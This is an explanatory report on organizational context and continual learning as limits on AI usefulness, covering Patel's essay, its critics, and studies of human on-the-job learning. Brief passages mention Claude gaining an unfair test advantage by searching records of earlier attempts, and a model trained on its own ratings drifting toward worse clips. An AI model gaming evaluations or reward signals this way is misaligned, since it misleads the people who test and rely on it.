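# Missing Context and On-the-Job Learning as Limits on the Usefulness of AI

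## How a deployed model works and what a new employee does differently

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Companies first used these models to answer questions and draft letters, and now give them longer office tasks. Many models score well on tests of professional skill but disappoint as workers. One explanation, much debated in 2025, is that a model lacks organizational context and does not improve with feedback as a new hire does. Organizational context is what a worker must know about a particular employer's people, systems, customers and past decisions to do the job well there.

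It is an open question whether this limit is a capability deficit or an integration problem, and it could easily be some of each. A capability deficit would remain until the model improved, however well a firm connected it to the workplace. A firm could solve an integration problem with the same model, through access, tooling, reorganized work or time.

Suppose a wholesaler of restaurant equipment sends its directors a two-page sales report every month. In early October, it gives the September sales spreadsheet and a copy of the August report to a language model and to an employee who started that morning, and asks each to produce the same thing for September. The spreadsheet adds up to $2.31 million, but the correct total is $2.17 million, because $140,000 of the entries are shipments to the firm's own branch in Canada. The manager takes those out by hand every month and nobody has ever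 written that down.

### Day one: what the weights hold

The model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Every connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set these weights. In pre-training, computers run enormous amounts of text through the network, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make it less wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses.

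By October the model's weights hold plenty that the wholesaler can use, including what a sales report looks like, how to total a column by region, and the accounting principle that a transfer between two branches of one company is not a sale, but they hold nothing about this wholesaler's spreadsheet. The new hire doesn't know the spreadsheet either, and perhaps knows less accounting, so on day one both are liable to report $2.31 million. The new hire has a manager nearby and is in the habit of asking questions. The model can ask too, if whoever set it up gave it a way to.

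When someone uses the model, the network computes a reply from the input text, but its weights, the numbers on its connections, do not change. Engineers call this inference. Most designs also lack a long-term memory that could be edited instead, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024).

Developers keep a deployed model's weights fixed partly by choice. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers freeze the model before evaluating it so that customers get the same model the testers examined. If the weights kept changing, a safety test from January might not apply to the model in use in June. New training also tends to overwrite what the model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.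 This could weaken the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, which is stored in the same weights. And if a model learns a harmful pattern, nobody has a reliable way to remove it from the weights, whereas an administrator can simply delete a misleading document.

Developers release new versions after gathering feedback, retraining and retesting. Bengio and colleagues also mention connecting a released model to databases of recent facts as a way to keep it current without repeating pre-training. None of this helps the wholesaler much. A general update is no more likely than the old version to contain anything about the Canadian branch.

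### After a correction: the context window

The model can use information about the firm only if that information is in its context window. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines the window as all the text a model can reference while it generates a response, including the response itself, and likens it to working memory. Instructions, documents, earlier messages and search results all take up space in it. Developers measure that space in tokens, which are pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. The largest Claude windows hold a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's user tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. Accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, so including the firm's whole archive makes the model less accurate even when the archive fits.

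The manager reads both drafts and tells each newcomer to take out the shipments to Canada because they aren't sales. Both return a corrected figure of $2.17 million. If the manager then asks for a chart by region, both will most likely leave out the Canadian shipments again, so they appear to have learned the same thing.

The correction made the model's input longer. With each new message, the software sends the model the whole conversation again, which now includes the correction. The model's weights stay the same. Improvement of this kind, within a session and from material in the context window, is called in-context learning. The name goes back to early work at OpenAI. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the model GPT-3 worked examples, such as English sentences with their French translations, followed by an unfinished example to complete.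 They typically used 10 to 100 examples because no more would fit in the model's window of 2,048 tokens.

Brown and colleagues deliberately chose a term that leaves open whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognizes one it met in training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes in-context learning in the second way, as activating knowledge from pre-training. That fits the Canadian shipments well enough, since the model's weights already contained the idea of a transfer between branches and the manager's comment pointed to it. It is less clear how this would explain the model's use of a rule that only this wholesaler has and that follows from no general principle.

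The new hire, meanwhile, has asked why the Canadian shipments are in the file and learned that the branch shares the main warehouse system. The hire now suspects that the monthly stock report, which nobody had asked about, has the same fault.

### A month later: what survives the session

A session is one continuous run of work with a model. The next session starts with the same weights and a context window that is empty except for whatever a person or program saved outside the model and loads back in. These saved notes, rules and records are called external memory.

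A model can lose information partway through a long session. When the window is nearly full, the software can replace the conversation history with a summary written by the model, a process called compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that the choice of what to keep is hard to reverse, and that it is difficult to know which details later steps will need. A summary such as "prepared the September sales report, manager approved it" would be accurate but would not help the model in November. One safeguard is to store a complete log of the session separately so that the software can fetch earlier passages, though these affect the model's output only once they are back in the window.

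Notes carry information from one session to another. In an example from Anthropic's tutorial, a user states a preference on a Tuesday and the model writes it down. On Thursday, the software inserts the note into a new conversation before the user's first message. The model's weights are the same on both days, so the effect comes entirely from the few lines of added text.

When the October report is due in early November, the new hire leaves out the Canadian shipments automatically, has worked out that one director reads only the regional table, and knows whom to call when the warehouse figures are late. Some of this is tacit knowledge, know-how that a person uses but has not written down and may be unable to put into words.

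How the model does in November depends on what was saved to external memory. If nothing was saved, it starts over as on day one and is liable to include the Canadian shipments in the total again. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an imaginary coding assistant that still makes the same mistake on a team's code after a hundred corrections. If the software saved a line about Canada and loads it in November, the model has what it needs on that point. People disagree about whether notes can also replace the rest of what the hire learned in October.

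### Changing the weights on purpose

A firm could in principle try to put the lesson into the weights by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of data. When Brown and colleagues described fine-tuning in 2020, it typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples per task. The wholesaler produces one report a month, so it would need about 83 years to produce a thousand. Fewer examples have been enough in some settings. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000, though a more powerful model had generated those examples.

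Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves from a given amount of experience. The new hire needed only one sentence from the manager, and so did the model within the session, so in-context learning can be very sample-efficient. But its effects end with the session, and ordinary fine-tuning, which does last, needs far more material than one manager's comment.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also changes the weights. The model repeatedly attempts tasks whose results a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct results. Mathematics and programming suit the method because a program can compare an answer with the known one or run the code. A program could check a monthly total too, but whoever built the checker would have to know about the Canadian shipments. It is much harder to check automatically whether the directors found the report useful.

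The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses the term continual learning only for systems whose weights change while they are in use. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses it for improvement through successive experience by any mechanism, including notes. The broader sense suits an employer better, because an employer cares more about whether a lesson lasts than about where it is stored. This report therefore uses continual learning to mean lasting improvement from successive experience, whether through weight updates or other means.

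### Agents, and the tests people give them

On its own, a model only produces text, so it cannot open the sales database. To do office work it needs a harness, which some writers call a scaffold. This is the software around a model that gives it tools, files, memory and instructions. The core of a harness is a loop. The model produces a request, such as a query for the September orders, and the harness runs the query and puts the resulting rows into the context window. The model then produces its next request, and so on until the report is done. An agent is a model working in such a loop.

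The harness largely determines what information the model can use. If it gives access to the old spreadsheets as well as the old reports, the model could compare August's spreadsheet with August's report, find that the totals differ by exactly the Canadian shipments, and infer the rule without the manager's help, as a curious new hire might. Without access to the spreadsheets, the same model could not make this comparison.

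Most of what the public hears about a model's ability comes from benchmarks, which are standard tests with a fixed set of tasks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a score on an agent benchmark reflects both the model and its harness. The guide also recommends starting every attempt at a task in a clean environment, because leftovers from earlier attempts distort the result. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the record of code changes from previous attempts. Starting clean is sound practice for a test of skill, but it removes the kind of carry-over from earlier work that an employer hopes to see in an employee's second month.

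A stateless evaluation resets the system before each task, so nothing carries over. In the notation of Asawa and colleagues, $x_t$ is the task at step $t$ and $\pi$ is the system's method of producing a response from the information it has. A stateless system responds with $\pi(x_t)$. A stateful system responds with $\pi(x_t, H_{t-1})$, where $H_{t-1}$ is the record of all earlier tasks and the rewards they earned. For the wholesaler, $x_t$ is this month's spreadsheet and instruction, and $H_{t-1}$ would include every earlier report and the manager's reaction to it. A stateless system cannot improve from one task to the next, however good $\pi$ is, so a stateless evaluation only measures how well it performs without experience of earlier tasks, like an employee on the first day.

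### Where a wrong total comes from

Suppose the October report reaches the manager in November and again includes the Canadian shipments in the total. At least three things could have caused this error, and it would look the same in each case.

Perhaps the rule was not in any instruction, note or file that the model could access. If so, a new hire with the same materials and nobody to ask would probably have made the same mistake.

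The model may also have had the rule in its context window and misapplied it. For example, it may have read "leave out Canada" and removed a restaurant chain in Toronto that is a real customer, or applied the rule to the headline figure but not to the regional table.

Alternatively, the manager may have corrected the model in October and the model may have applied the correction that afternoon, but nothing saved it for use in November.

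A manager can tell these causes apart by checking what was in the context window when the model produced the total. If the rule was there, the model misused it. If it was not, the manager can add it and run the task again. If the new total is correct, the missing rule was the problem; if it is wrong again, the model would have misused the rule anyway. The November session alone can't show whether a missing rule was never supplied or was taught and then lost, so the manager has to check the history. The difference matters to the firm because it has already paid for the teaching if the rule was lost.

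Real cases will not always be easy to classify. The rule might be in an old email that the model could have searched for but didn't. The model had access to the email, so this seems closer to misuse, though a firm might reasonably say that it never supplied the rule. Or suppose the note says "leave out shipments to Canada", and in January the wholesaler opens a branch in Mexico. The model follows the note exactly and counts the Mexican shipments as sales. The new hire, who had asked in October why the Canadian shipments were in the file, leaves both out.

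## The argument that models fail at jobs because they do not learn

In June 2025 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel published a widely read essay, *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Some of Patel's guests expected it within two years and others in twenty, and his own attempts to use language models for work had moved him toward the later dates.

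Patel was answering a common claim that even if AI progress stopped, the models of the day would still change the economy more than the internet did. On that view, large companies had not rebuilt their work around the models because their managers were slow to adapt. Patel didn't blame the managers. He thought it was hard to get the same kind of work from a model as from a person. He returned to slow adoption in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*.

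### Four premises and a conclusion

Patel's reasoning can be set out like this:

1. People are valuable as workers mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements with practice. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. A language model does not improve in this way from a user's feedback.
3. Nothing the user can do instead makes up for it, whether that is rewriting the prompt, summarizing past sessions or training the model specially for the job.
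4. Firms cannot rearrange their work so that they no longer need workers who improve.

Therefore, if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have gone away.

Patel never states premise 4 outright. He says that models may do many subtasks passably and still be unable to work as employees. But his conclusion depends on the premise, because a firm that could divide all its work into such subtasks wouldn't need employees. The 25% is Patel's judgment and isn't calculated from the premises, though it would still be an enormous change.

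Anthropic researchers Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas had taken the opposite view on Patel's podcast. Bricken said that even if progress "totally stalls", we should expect white-collar tasks to be automated within five years, because they are so valuable and data on them is so easy to collect. Patel answered that more data would change little, because the models would still be unable to build up context.

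Bricken and Patel may disagree less than they seem to. Bricken was talking about tasks and Patel about employment, and Patel agrees that AI will take over many tasks. They disagree about how much of a job remains after that. Neither claim can be tested directly, because both are about a world in which AI stopped improving in 2025.

### A hundred hours of podcast work

Patel's evidence is his own experience. He estimated that he had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools to help produce the podcast. The tools used language models to make automatic transcripts readable, find clips worth posting on social media, and write essays with him passage by passage. These jobs are short and self-contained, and their input and output are text, so they should suit a language model as well as any job does. Patel rated the models 5 out of 10 at them.

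The rating alone is weak evidence. It reflects one user's taste and the models of early 2025. A 5 could mean that the model lacked information about what Patel's audience likes, or that it would have written mediocre prose however much information it had.

When Patel and a model wrote an essay together, the model's suggestions for the first four paragraphs or so were bad. He rewrote those paragraphs from scratch and showed the model his versions. It then began to make good suggestions, but the improvement was gone by the next session. So the model could write closer to Patel's taste once it had examples in its context window. This looks like the third way the wholesaler's total could go wrong, where someone teaches the lesson but nothing saves it.

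Patel saw something similar with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He and the agent would work out an improvement to some code, but after compaction shortened the session history to a summary, the agent would often undo the improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

Patel's human editors had become extremely good without anyone designing a training course for them. They noticed small things themselves and thought about what the audience responded to. Claude 4 Opus, then a leading model, could technically rewrite a transcript, but Patel still hired a person to do it.

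### Whether learning is what the models lack

The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied to the essay point by point in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* and collected other people's replies there. In one of them, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay but doubted that premise 1 explains why models fall short. He thought something other than a failure to learn on the job limits them on most useful tasks.

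Greenblatt's example was software engineering, where in mid-2025 a model working alone did worse than a person given three hours for the same task. Three hours is too short to get to know an employer, so the person's advantage can't have come from months of accumulated context. Greenblatt attributed the model's worse performance to models being bad agents or getting confused. He acknowledged that Patel's podcast tasks might be different.

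He also thought Patel drew an odd line between intelligence and learning, since people often count how fast someone learns on the job as part of their intelligence. By that definition, a model that scores well on tests but learns nothing from a month of corrections has one kind of intelligence and too little of another. The contrast in premise 1 therefore depends partly on how "intelligence" is defined, though this doesn't weaken the argument much.

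Hardly anyone disputed premise 2. Mowshowitz agreed that continual learning was not solved. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also agreed with Patel on the podcast some months later. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sounded more hopeful about a solution in August 2025. The main disagreement was over whether users could get the same benefit by other means.

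### Whether prompts, summaries and custom training can replace it

Patel compares prompting to teaching the saxophone by sending each beginner away after one mistake and giving the next one written notes. Mowshowitz thought many of Patel's complaints were a "Skill Issue", meaning that Patel could fix the problems by using the same model with better technique.

For the essays, Mowshowitz suggested starting each session by giving the model a collection of examples from earlier ones. If, as Patel reports, a few rewritten paragraphs were enough to improve the model's suggestions, a file of several dozen should help from the first paragraph.

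To keep code improvements from being undone, Mowshowitz suggested writing a comment in the code, as programmers already do, that explains the improvement and why to keep it. He admitted he didn't know whether this worked yet. It also depends on somebody realizing at the time that the reason is worth writing down. Patel worried about experience that nobody thinks to record or could easily put into words, and he expected text summaries to work least well outside software, where less of the work is text.

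Mowshowitz also suggested more ambitious options. A user could give a model access to millions of words of stored material, build it new tools, or have several copies handle different steps under different instructions. They could also train a LoRA, a small set of additional weights that adapts a model without changing its original weights. Mowshowitz thought a team that concentrated on the problem could solve it with perhaps ten such tricks. This was an informed guess, and he didn't build the tools to check it.

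Mowshowitz also objected to the comparison with people. Patel's hundred hours come to two and a half working weeks. Many employees cost their employers more than they bring in for years, and an American doctor needs college, four years of medical school and then a residency that requires a subsidy. Mowshowitz quoted an estimate from Claude Opus, which he found reasonable, that people spend one hour learning for every two they work, and that a little less than half of that learning happens on the job.

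This is a fair point about time, but Patel had to plan and make every improvement to his tools himself, while his editors worked out many of their own improvements on the job. The hours he spent on them were therefore only part of what went into their training.

The remaining option is custom training. Patel objected that reinforcement learning would require someone to build a practice environment for each part of an editor's work, which no human editor ever needed. He could imagine a model that turned general feedback into checkable practice problems and trained itself on them, but this sounded very hard to him, and he didn't know how well it would generalize to different kinds of work.

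Greenblatt answered that reinforcement learning doesn't have to work that way. In his view, a person on the job mostly notices that something went well or badly, either from a coworker or from the result, and adjusts. A developer could train a model on the same two signals, though Greenblatt said it would learn less than a person because current models are worse at two things.

One difficulty is getting models to judge their own work reliably while training them to score well by that judgment. Suppose a model picks podcast clips and rates its own choices, and training reinforces whatever earns a high rating. If the ratings lean even slightly toward clips in which people shout, the model will pick more and more of them, and its ratings will rise while the clips get worse.

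The other is sample efficiency. People learn more from each correction than models do, partly because they work out what caused the good or bad result. This advantage matters most where feedback is rare.

Greenblatt said that both of these were differences of degree and that models were improving at both. He guessed that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would be enough for Patel's podcast tasks, and that no company had yet made this an easy-to-use feature.

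He may be right that no sharp line separates the two kinds of learning. But a difference of degree can still decide whether a method is usable. The wholesaler's monthly reports, for example, come far too slowly for ordinary fine-tuning. Patel himself later described the problem in similar terms. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, he treats sample efficiency and continual learning as closely connected, because a single job produces so little data.

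### Whether firms can rearrange the work

Mowshowitz rejected Patel's conclusion outright. He argued that even if models stayed at about their 2025 level, firms would in time build their work around what the models can do rather than give up because a model didn't fit a job designed for a person. Rohit, a commentator whose reply Mowshowitz included in his collection, similarly asked whether a transformed economy needs humanlike labor, or whether a different workflow could get enough value from the labor that models already provide.

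The wholesaler could do this quite easily. If the warehouse system put shipments to the Canadian branch in a separate file, the model could total the sales correctly without anyone teaching it to subtract them. But the new hire had also begun to suspect that the stock report had the same fault, and rearranging the sales file would not fix faults that nobody has found yet.

Another of Mowshowitz's arguments concerns the condition "if progress stopped" in Patel's conclusion. In 2025 most companies had little reason to spend heavily on fitting their work to a particular model, because a better one would arrive within months. If progress had stalled, that spending would have become more worthwhile, and companies could have copied whatever worked. A company with a large computing budget could train a model for one narrow role and teach it to pass anything unfamiliar to a supervisor, as it would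 tell a junior employee to do. So the small amount of rebuilding that firms had done by June 2025 is weak evidence of how much they would have done if no better models had been coming.

This seems to be the weakest point in Patel's argument, at least as support for a figure as low as 25%. Neither writer offers evidence about how many jobs a firm could divide up in this way. Although Greenblatt disagreed with Patel about training, he also doubted that massive white-collar automation would come without further progress in AI.

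### The forecasts and how they stand

Patel attached dates to two abilities at which he would take an even bet.

The earlier date, 2028, was for an AI that could do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week. It would have to collect receipts from different websites, work out what was missing, email people for invoices, fill in the form and send it to the tax authority. Douglas and Bricken had told Patel that they expected something like this by the end of 2026.

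Patel gave three reasons for expecting it later. An AI might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, which would make each training attempt slow and expensive. Developers had no collection of recorded computer use comparable to the text on the internet. And even ideas that look simple take time to get working. Two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, the OpenAI model that showed what reinforcement learning on checkable problems could do.

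Mowshowitz disagreed with all three. He pointed out that tax work breaks down into small steps that a person or another AI can check, and that most of the steps are common and easy. He thought the data problem was highly solvable. He also said that developers needed about four months to build o1 once they knew the idea worked, and that they spent the rest of the two years coming up with the idea and committing to it.

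By mid-2026 Patel's caution looked justified. In his June essay he asks why AI had improved so much more slowly at using computers than at programming or mathematics, although it is easy to check whether a tax return was submitted. Part of his answer is that developers can run a thousand copies of an agent on identical copies of a programming problem, but can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers have to build imitations of such sites, which takes a lot of labor, though he thinks AI will soon be good enough at programming to build them itself. Patel's own forecast has two more years to run, but Douglas and Bricken's has less than a month, and nothing in Patel's account suggests that theirs will come true.

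The later date was 2032, for AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. Patel's example was an AI video editor that, after six months, would understand his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would. He saw no obvious way to add this kind of learning to existing models, but seven years seemed long enough to find one, given that OpenAI had only just released the first GPT seven years earlier.

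Patel thought a model that could learn on the job might become a superintelligence quite quickly, without any further advance in its algorithms. A human editor's experience stays with that editor, but copies of one model could pool what they learned in thousands of different jobs. This is why, in the same essay, he was gloomy about the next few years but expected wild changes in the decades after.

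Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, accepted nearly all of this and disputed only the date. He saw a 50% chance of human-like learning by the end of 2028. He expected AI to become better than people at programming, then speed up AI research, and then take it over. An advance that seems likely to come in 2032 would then arrive within months. In the scenario, developers start with a crude method, adding a round of fine-tuning every week and later every day, partly on data from real jobs, until they find something better.

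Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was less sure that AI would arrive so soon. But he thought that this limit might hold until someone discovered a trick that removed it, as had happened with reasoning models. Mowshowitz was inclined to bet against Patel on both dates.

Greenblatt's comment included a calculation of what human-like learning would mean. He put the computation a human brain does in a lifetime at about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations and expected developers to be using $10^{27}$ for a single training run soon. Dividing one by the other gives

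$$\frac{10^{27}}{3 \times 10^{23}} \approx 3{,}300$$

human lifetimes. A model that learned as efficiently as a top human learner, for the same computation, could therefore have thousands of lifetimes of experience almost at once and would be far beyond any person. Greenblatt concluded that AI would probably automate AI research before it learned that efficiently.

As of late 2026, nobody had built the learner that Patel described. In August, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he still held that AI can't do whole jobs as competently as people if it can only write notes from one session to the next. In September he interviewed three AI researchers for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to Zhang Yaqi's Chinese-language report *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), one of them, Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, said that when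 developers keep making small updates to a model for a single company by fine-tuning or similar methods, catastrophic forgetting sets in after several hundred updates. Reinforcement learning does less of this damage because it changes the weights very little, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge.

Even so, several people in the debate had moved their forecasts earlier. Patel's June essay sketches what continual learning might look like at the end of 2027. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast episode from November 2026, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while the researcher Ege Erdil gives 2040 as the median date for full automation. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance that an AI able to take over AI research arrives in 2027 at somewhat under half. If nobody acts to slow progress, he would be surprised to see nothing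 close to it by the end of 2028.

### Superintelligence by 2030, and no video editor yet

Patel also came to expect faster progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, 2026, he wrote that earlier that year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

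AI's progress in mathematics did a lot to change Patel's mind. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 it took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Patel thinks AI will make similar progress in AI research, because much of that work is just as easy to check. For example, developers can measure how well a new design predicts text it has not seen. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI shows little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI companies care much less about new theory than mathematicians do and mostly want methods that work.

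Eleven days later Patel answered his critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. Recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI, which then does the same. One reader, who used AI at work every day, said his earlier essay didn't match what he saw there. Patel largely agreed about present models. He said they were still worse than people at almost everything, and that their lack of basic learning abilities made them less productive. GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, he said, but it "can't be my video editor".

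Patel can hold both views because they are about different systems. GPT-6 is the model companies can use now, and it doesn't learn an editor's job. The superintelligence would be a later system that automated AI researchers would help create. He expects these researchers to make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and he thinks a successor would then be capable in the general way that people are. For this to happen, a model only has to become very good at AI research, without first learning anyone's job from feedback.

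Kokotajlo had given essentially this answer in June 2025, and Patel has now accepted it. Patel has dropped his further judgment that no solution was likely within the next few years. He still holds premise 2, since he continues to say that models lack the learning ability people have. He also holds premise 3 if he still believes what he wrote about notes in August. The 25% conclusion is unaffected because it describes a world in which progress stops.

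The video editor is also some evidence against Greenblatt's suggestion that models mostly fall short for other reasons. Models became much better agents in the year and a half after he made it. Patel cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If poor agency and confusion had been the whole problem, video editing should have improved too. But the evidence is thin, because it is still one employer's opinion and video is hard for models for reasons unrelated to learning. By Patel's figure, an hour of video takes up as much of the context window as a million tokens of text.

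Patel's team does use AI to help its editor. According to a paid sponsor's message with the September episode, whenever the editor posts a rough cut, an agent opens the transcript and matches Patel's notes to the moments they refer to. The arrangement it describes is what one would expect from the 2025 essay, with AI handling a subtask of a job that a person still does.

Cindy Wu, another critic whom Patel answered, doubted that AI research would lead to general ability. Wu argued that to improve AI by trial and measurement, someone must first turn a vague goal into a measure that the AI can't game, and that this is most of the work. Patel replied that good measures of general ability exist, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. That would at least test sample efficiency, which Greenblatt had named as one of the two things models were worse at. But video games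 come with a score, so an AI could become very quick at learning new ones and still be slow to learn what one show's audience likes from a handful of sometimes conflicting comments a week.

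## What organizational context is and how much it matters to human workers

It helps to sort organizational context by what a firm would have to do to supply it to a model, because some of it would be much easier to pass on than the rest. Patel's video editor, for example, knows a great deal about one show. Old notes on rough cuts could go into a folder, but a sense of when a joke has run too long probably couldn't.

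### Five kinds of context

The restaurant-equipment wholesaler keeps its August report and the spreadsheet it is based on in a shared folder. This context is written down and accessible, so a model with a search tool can get it. The model still has to look for the right file and choose the current price list rather than the two old ones stored with it.

Other context is written down, but the worker doesn't have access to it. The discounts that each restaurant chain has negotiated are in the finance department's contract files, which neither the model nor the new hire can open. The model needs permission to read them, and the firm may have good reasons to refuse, since a model that can read confidential contracts can also quote them to the wrong person.

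The rule about Canadian shipments is unwritten, but one question to the manager would reveal it. Knowing to ask is the hard part, because a total of $2.31 million looks as plausible as $2.17 million.

Some context is tacit. Suppose the wholesaler's oldest salesperson can often tell from a phone call that a restaurant is about to stop paying its bills, and can't explain how. People usually learn this kind of knowledge through practice. To learn it, a model would need many such calls and a record of what happened to each customer afterwards.

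Some questions are not yet settled. Suppose that in October a hotel returns $60,000 of ovens it bought in September. Should the firm correct the September figure or subtract the return from October's? If this has never come up, searching and asking around won't turn up an answer, and somebody with authority has to decide. The firm could give the model that authority for small amounts, as it might with a trusted employee.

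A piece of context can change from one kind to another. Once the manager writes down the Canadian rule, people can find it by searching, and once an accountant has made a decision about the ovens, the next person can ask what it was.

The classic account of knowledge scattered like this is the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek was asking how a society should organize its economy, and he doubted that choosing the right experts would solve much of the problem. Experts have scientific knowledge of general rules, but a great deal depends on "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". Practically everyone has some knowledge of this kind that nobody else has, and others benefit from it only if they leave that person the decisions that depend on it.

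Much like Hayek's experts, a language model has plenty of general knowledge but knows almost nothing about this warehouse this week. Hayek's argument also suggests leaving the decision with whoever has the information, instead of telling the model more. The manager could keep taking out the Canadian shipments by hand and let the model do the rest of the report.

### Unsaid or unsayable

This part of Hayek's argument applies even to knowledge that is easy to express. In *Tacit Knowing*, the philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) was concerned with knowledge that is hard to express. People can ride a bicycle or swim without being able to say how they keep their balance or stay afloat. The phrase people usually quote from Polanyi, "we can know more than we can tell", is in *The Tacit Dimension*.

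Polanyi explained this by saying that when people attend to one thing, they rely on many others that they aren't attending to. They can describe what they attend to, but may be unsure or ignorant of what they rely on. Concentrating on one of those details doesn't help much, because its meaning comes from its part in the whole and is lost when someone looks at it alone. A salesperson who listened only for pauses might stop hearing that the customer was in trouble.

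Polanyi also considered the act of putting the details together to be tacit. If he is right, even a complete list of the details wouldn't give a beginner the skill.

People discussing workplaces often call knowledge "tacit" when it just hasn't been written down. One way to distinguish this from knowledge that words can't convey is to ask the person who knows, pass the answer to an equally skilled outsider, and see whether the outsider now gets it right. An outsider who was told the Canadian rule would get it right, so that rule was merely unsaid, but one who was told how to ride a bicycle would still fall off.

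Patel's taste in essays may be somewhere in between. He might have struggled to state it, but a model learned some of it from a few rewritten paragraphs, so examples can apparently convey what their author can't state as a rule.

### Surgeons at a second hospital

Ideally, we would measure the value of context by moving a skilled worker from a familiar organization to an unfamiliar one. Heart surgery comes close to this experiment, because many surgeons operate at more than one hospital. *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006) used patient deaths to compare the quality of these surgeons' work across hospitals within short periods. A surgeon brings the same training to both hospitals, so general skill can't explain why the results differ.

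The more operations a surgeon had recently done at a hospital, the better that surgeon's patients did there, but recent operations at other hospitals brought no significant improvement. This suggests that some of what surgeons gain from practice is specific to the hospital where they get it.

Huckman and Pisano give preliminary evidence that the benefit comes from the surgeon's familiarity with the hospital's assets, which could mean anything from its equipment to its nurses. The nurses also get used to the surgeon, so part of the benefit may come from what other people know. Surgeons may also bring more patients to a hospital because their patients already do well there, in which case their experience at that hospital would be partly a result of their success.

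A later study, *Single Versus Multi-Center Surgeons' Risk-Adjusted Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Procedural Outcomes*, suggests how large the effect is. It compares deaths in more than 540,000 first-time bypass operations with the number expected from the patients' risks. Surgeons who worked at several hospitals had 1.01 times the expected deaths at their main hospital and 1.17 times at the others, which is about 16% higher. Surgeons who worked at only one hospital had 0.97 times the expected deaths. Some of the secondary hospitals may have worse results whoever operates, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference.

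Some kinds of surgical experience also transfer between hospitals better than others. *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience* followed 71 heart surgeons through more than 6,500 procedures in the ten years after a breakthrough operation came into use. Experience with that operation improved results more than experience with related ones, but it was more specific to the hospital where the surgeon gained it.

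But these surgeons were still good surgeons at their second hospital. In a job that relies so heavily on training and standard procedure, local knowledge seems to have a modest effect on patient deaths, though even that matters a great deal.

### How long new hires take

Employers see the cost of missing context whenever they hire. The 2005 MIT Sloan Management Review article *Getting New Hires Up to Speed Quickly* describes newcomers as a net drain at first, because they draw a salary and take up their colleagues' time without producing much. It cites a Mellon Financial Corp. study, which estimated that the productivity lost while new and transferred employees learned was between 1% and 2.5% of revenue. Clerical hires took eight weeks on average to become fully productive, professionals 20, and executives 26 or more.

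By these averages, the wholesaler's new hire, who started in early October, would reach full productivity in early December if the job is clerical and in late February if it is professional. The figures are old, and they don't measure context alone, because new hires also spend some of those weeks learning skills they could use at any employer.

### Five minutes or ninety

The most direct comparison for software comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a paper from METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. The paper used five recent issues, which are requests to fix or add something, from one of METR's own code repositories. The METR staff who maintained the code resolved these issues as part of their normal work, and outside contractors then tried some of the same ones. METR's contractors are skilled professionals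 with about five years of relevant experience on average.

The maintainers graded each contractor's solution as they would a colleague's. A score of 1 meant the solution could go into the code as it was, 0.75 meant it had small flaws but could still go in, and 0.25 meant it needed minor changes first. METR split one issue in two, making six tasks, and has times from both groups for four of them.

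| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Extra time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting script that stops with a file error | 5 min | 81 min | 76 min | 1 |
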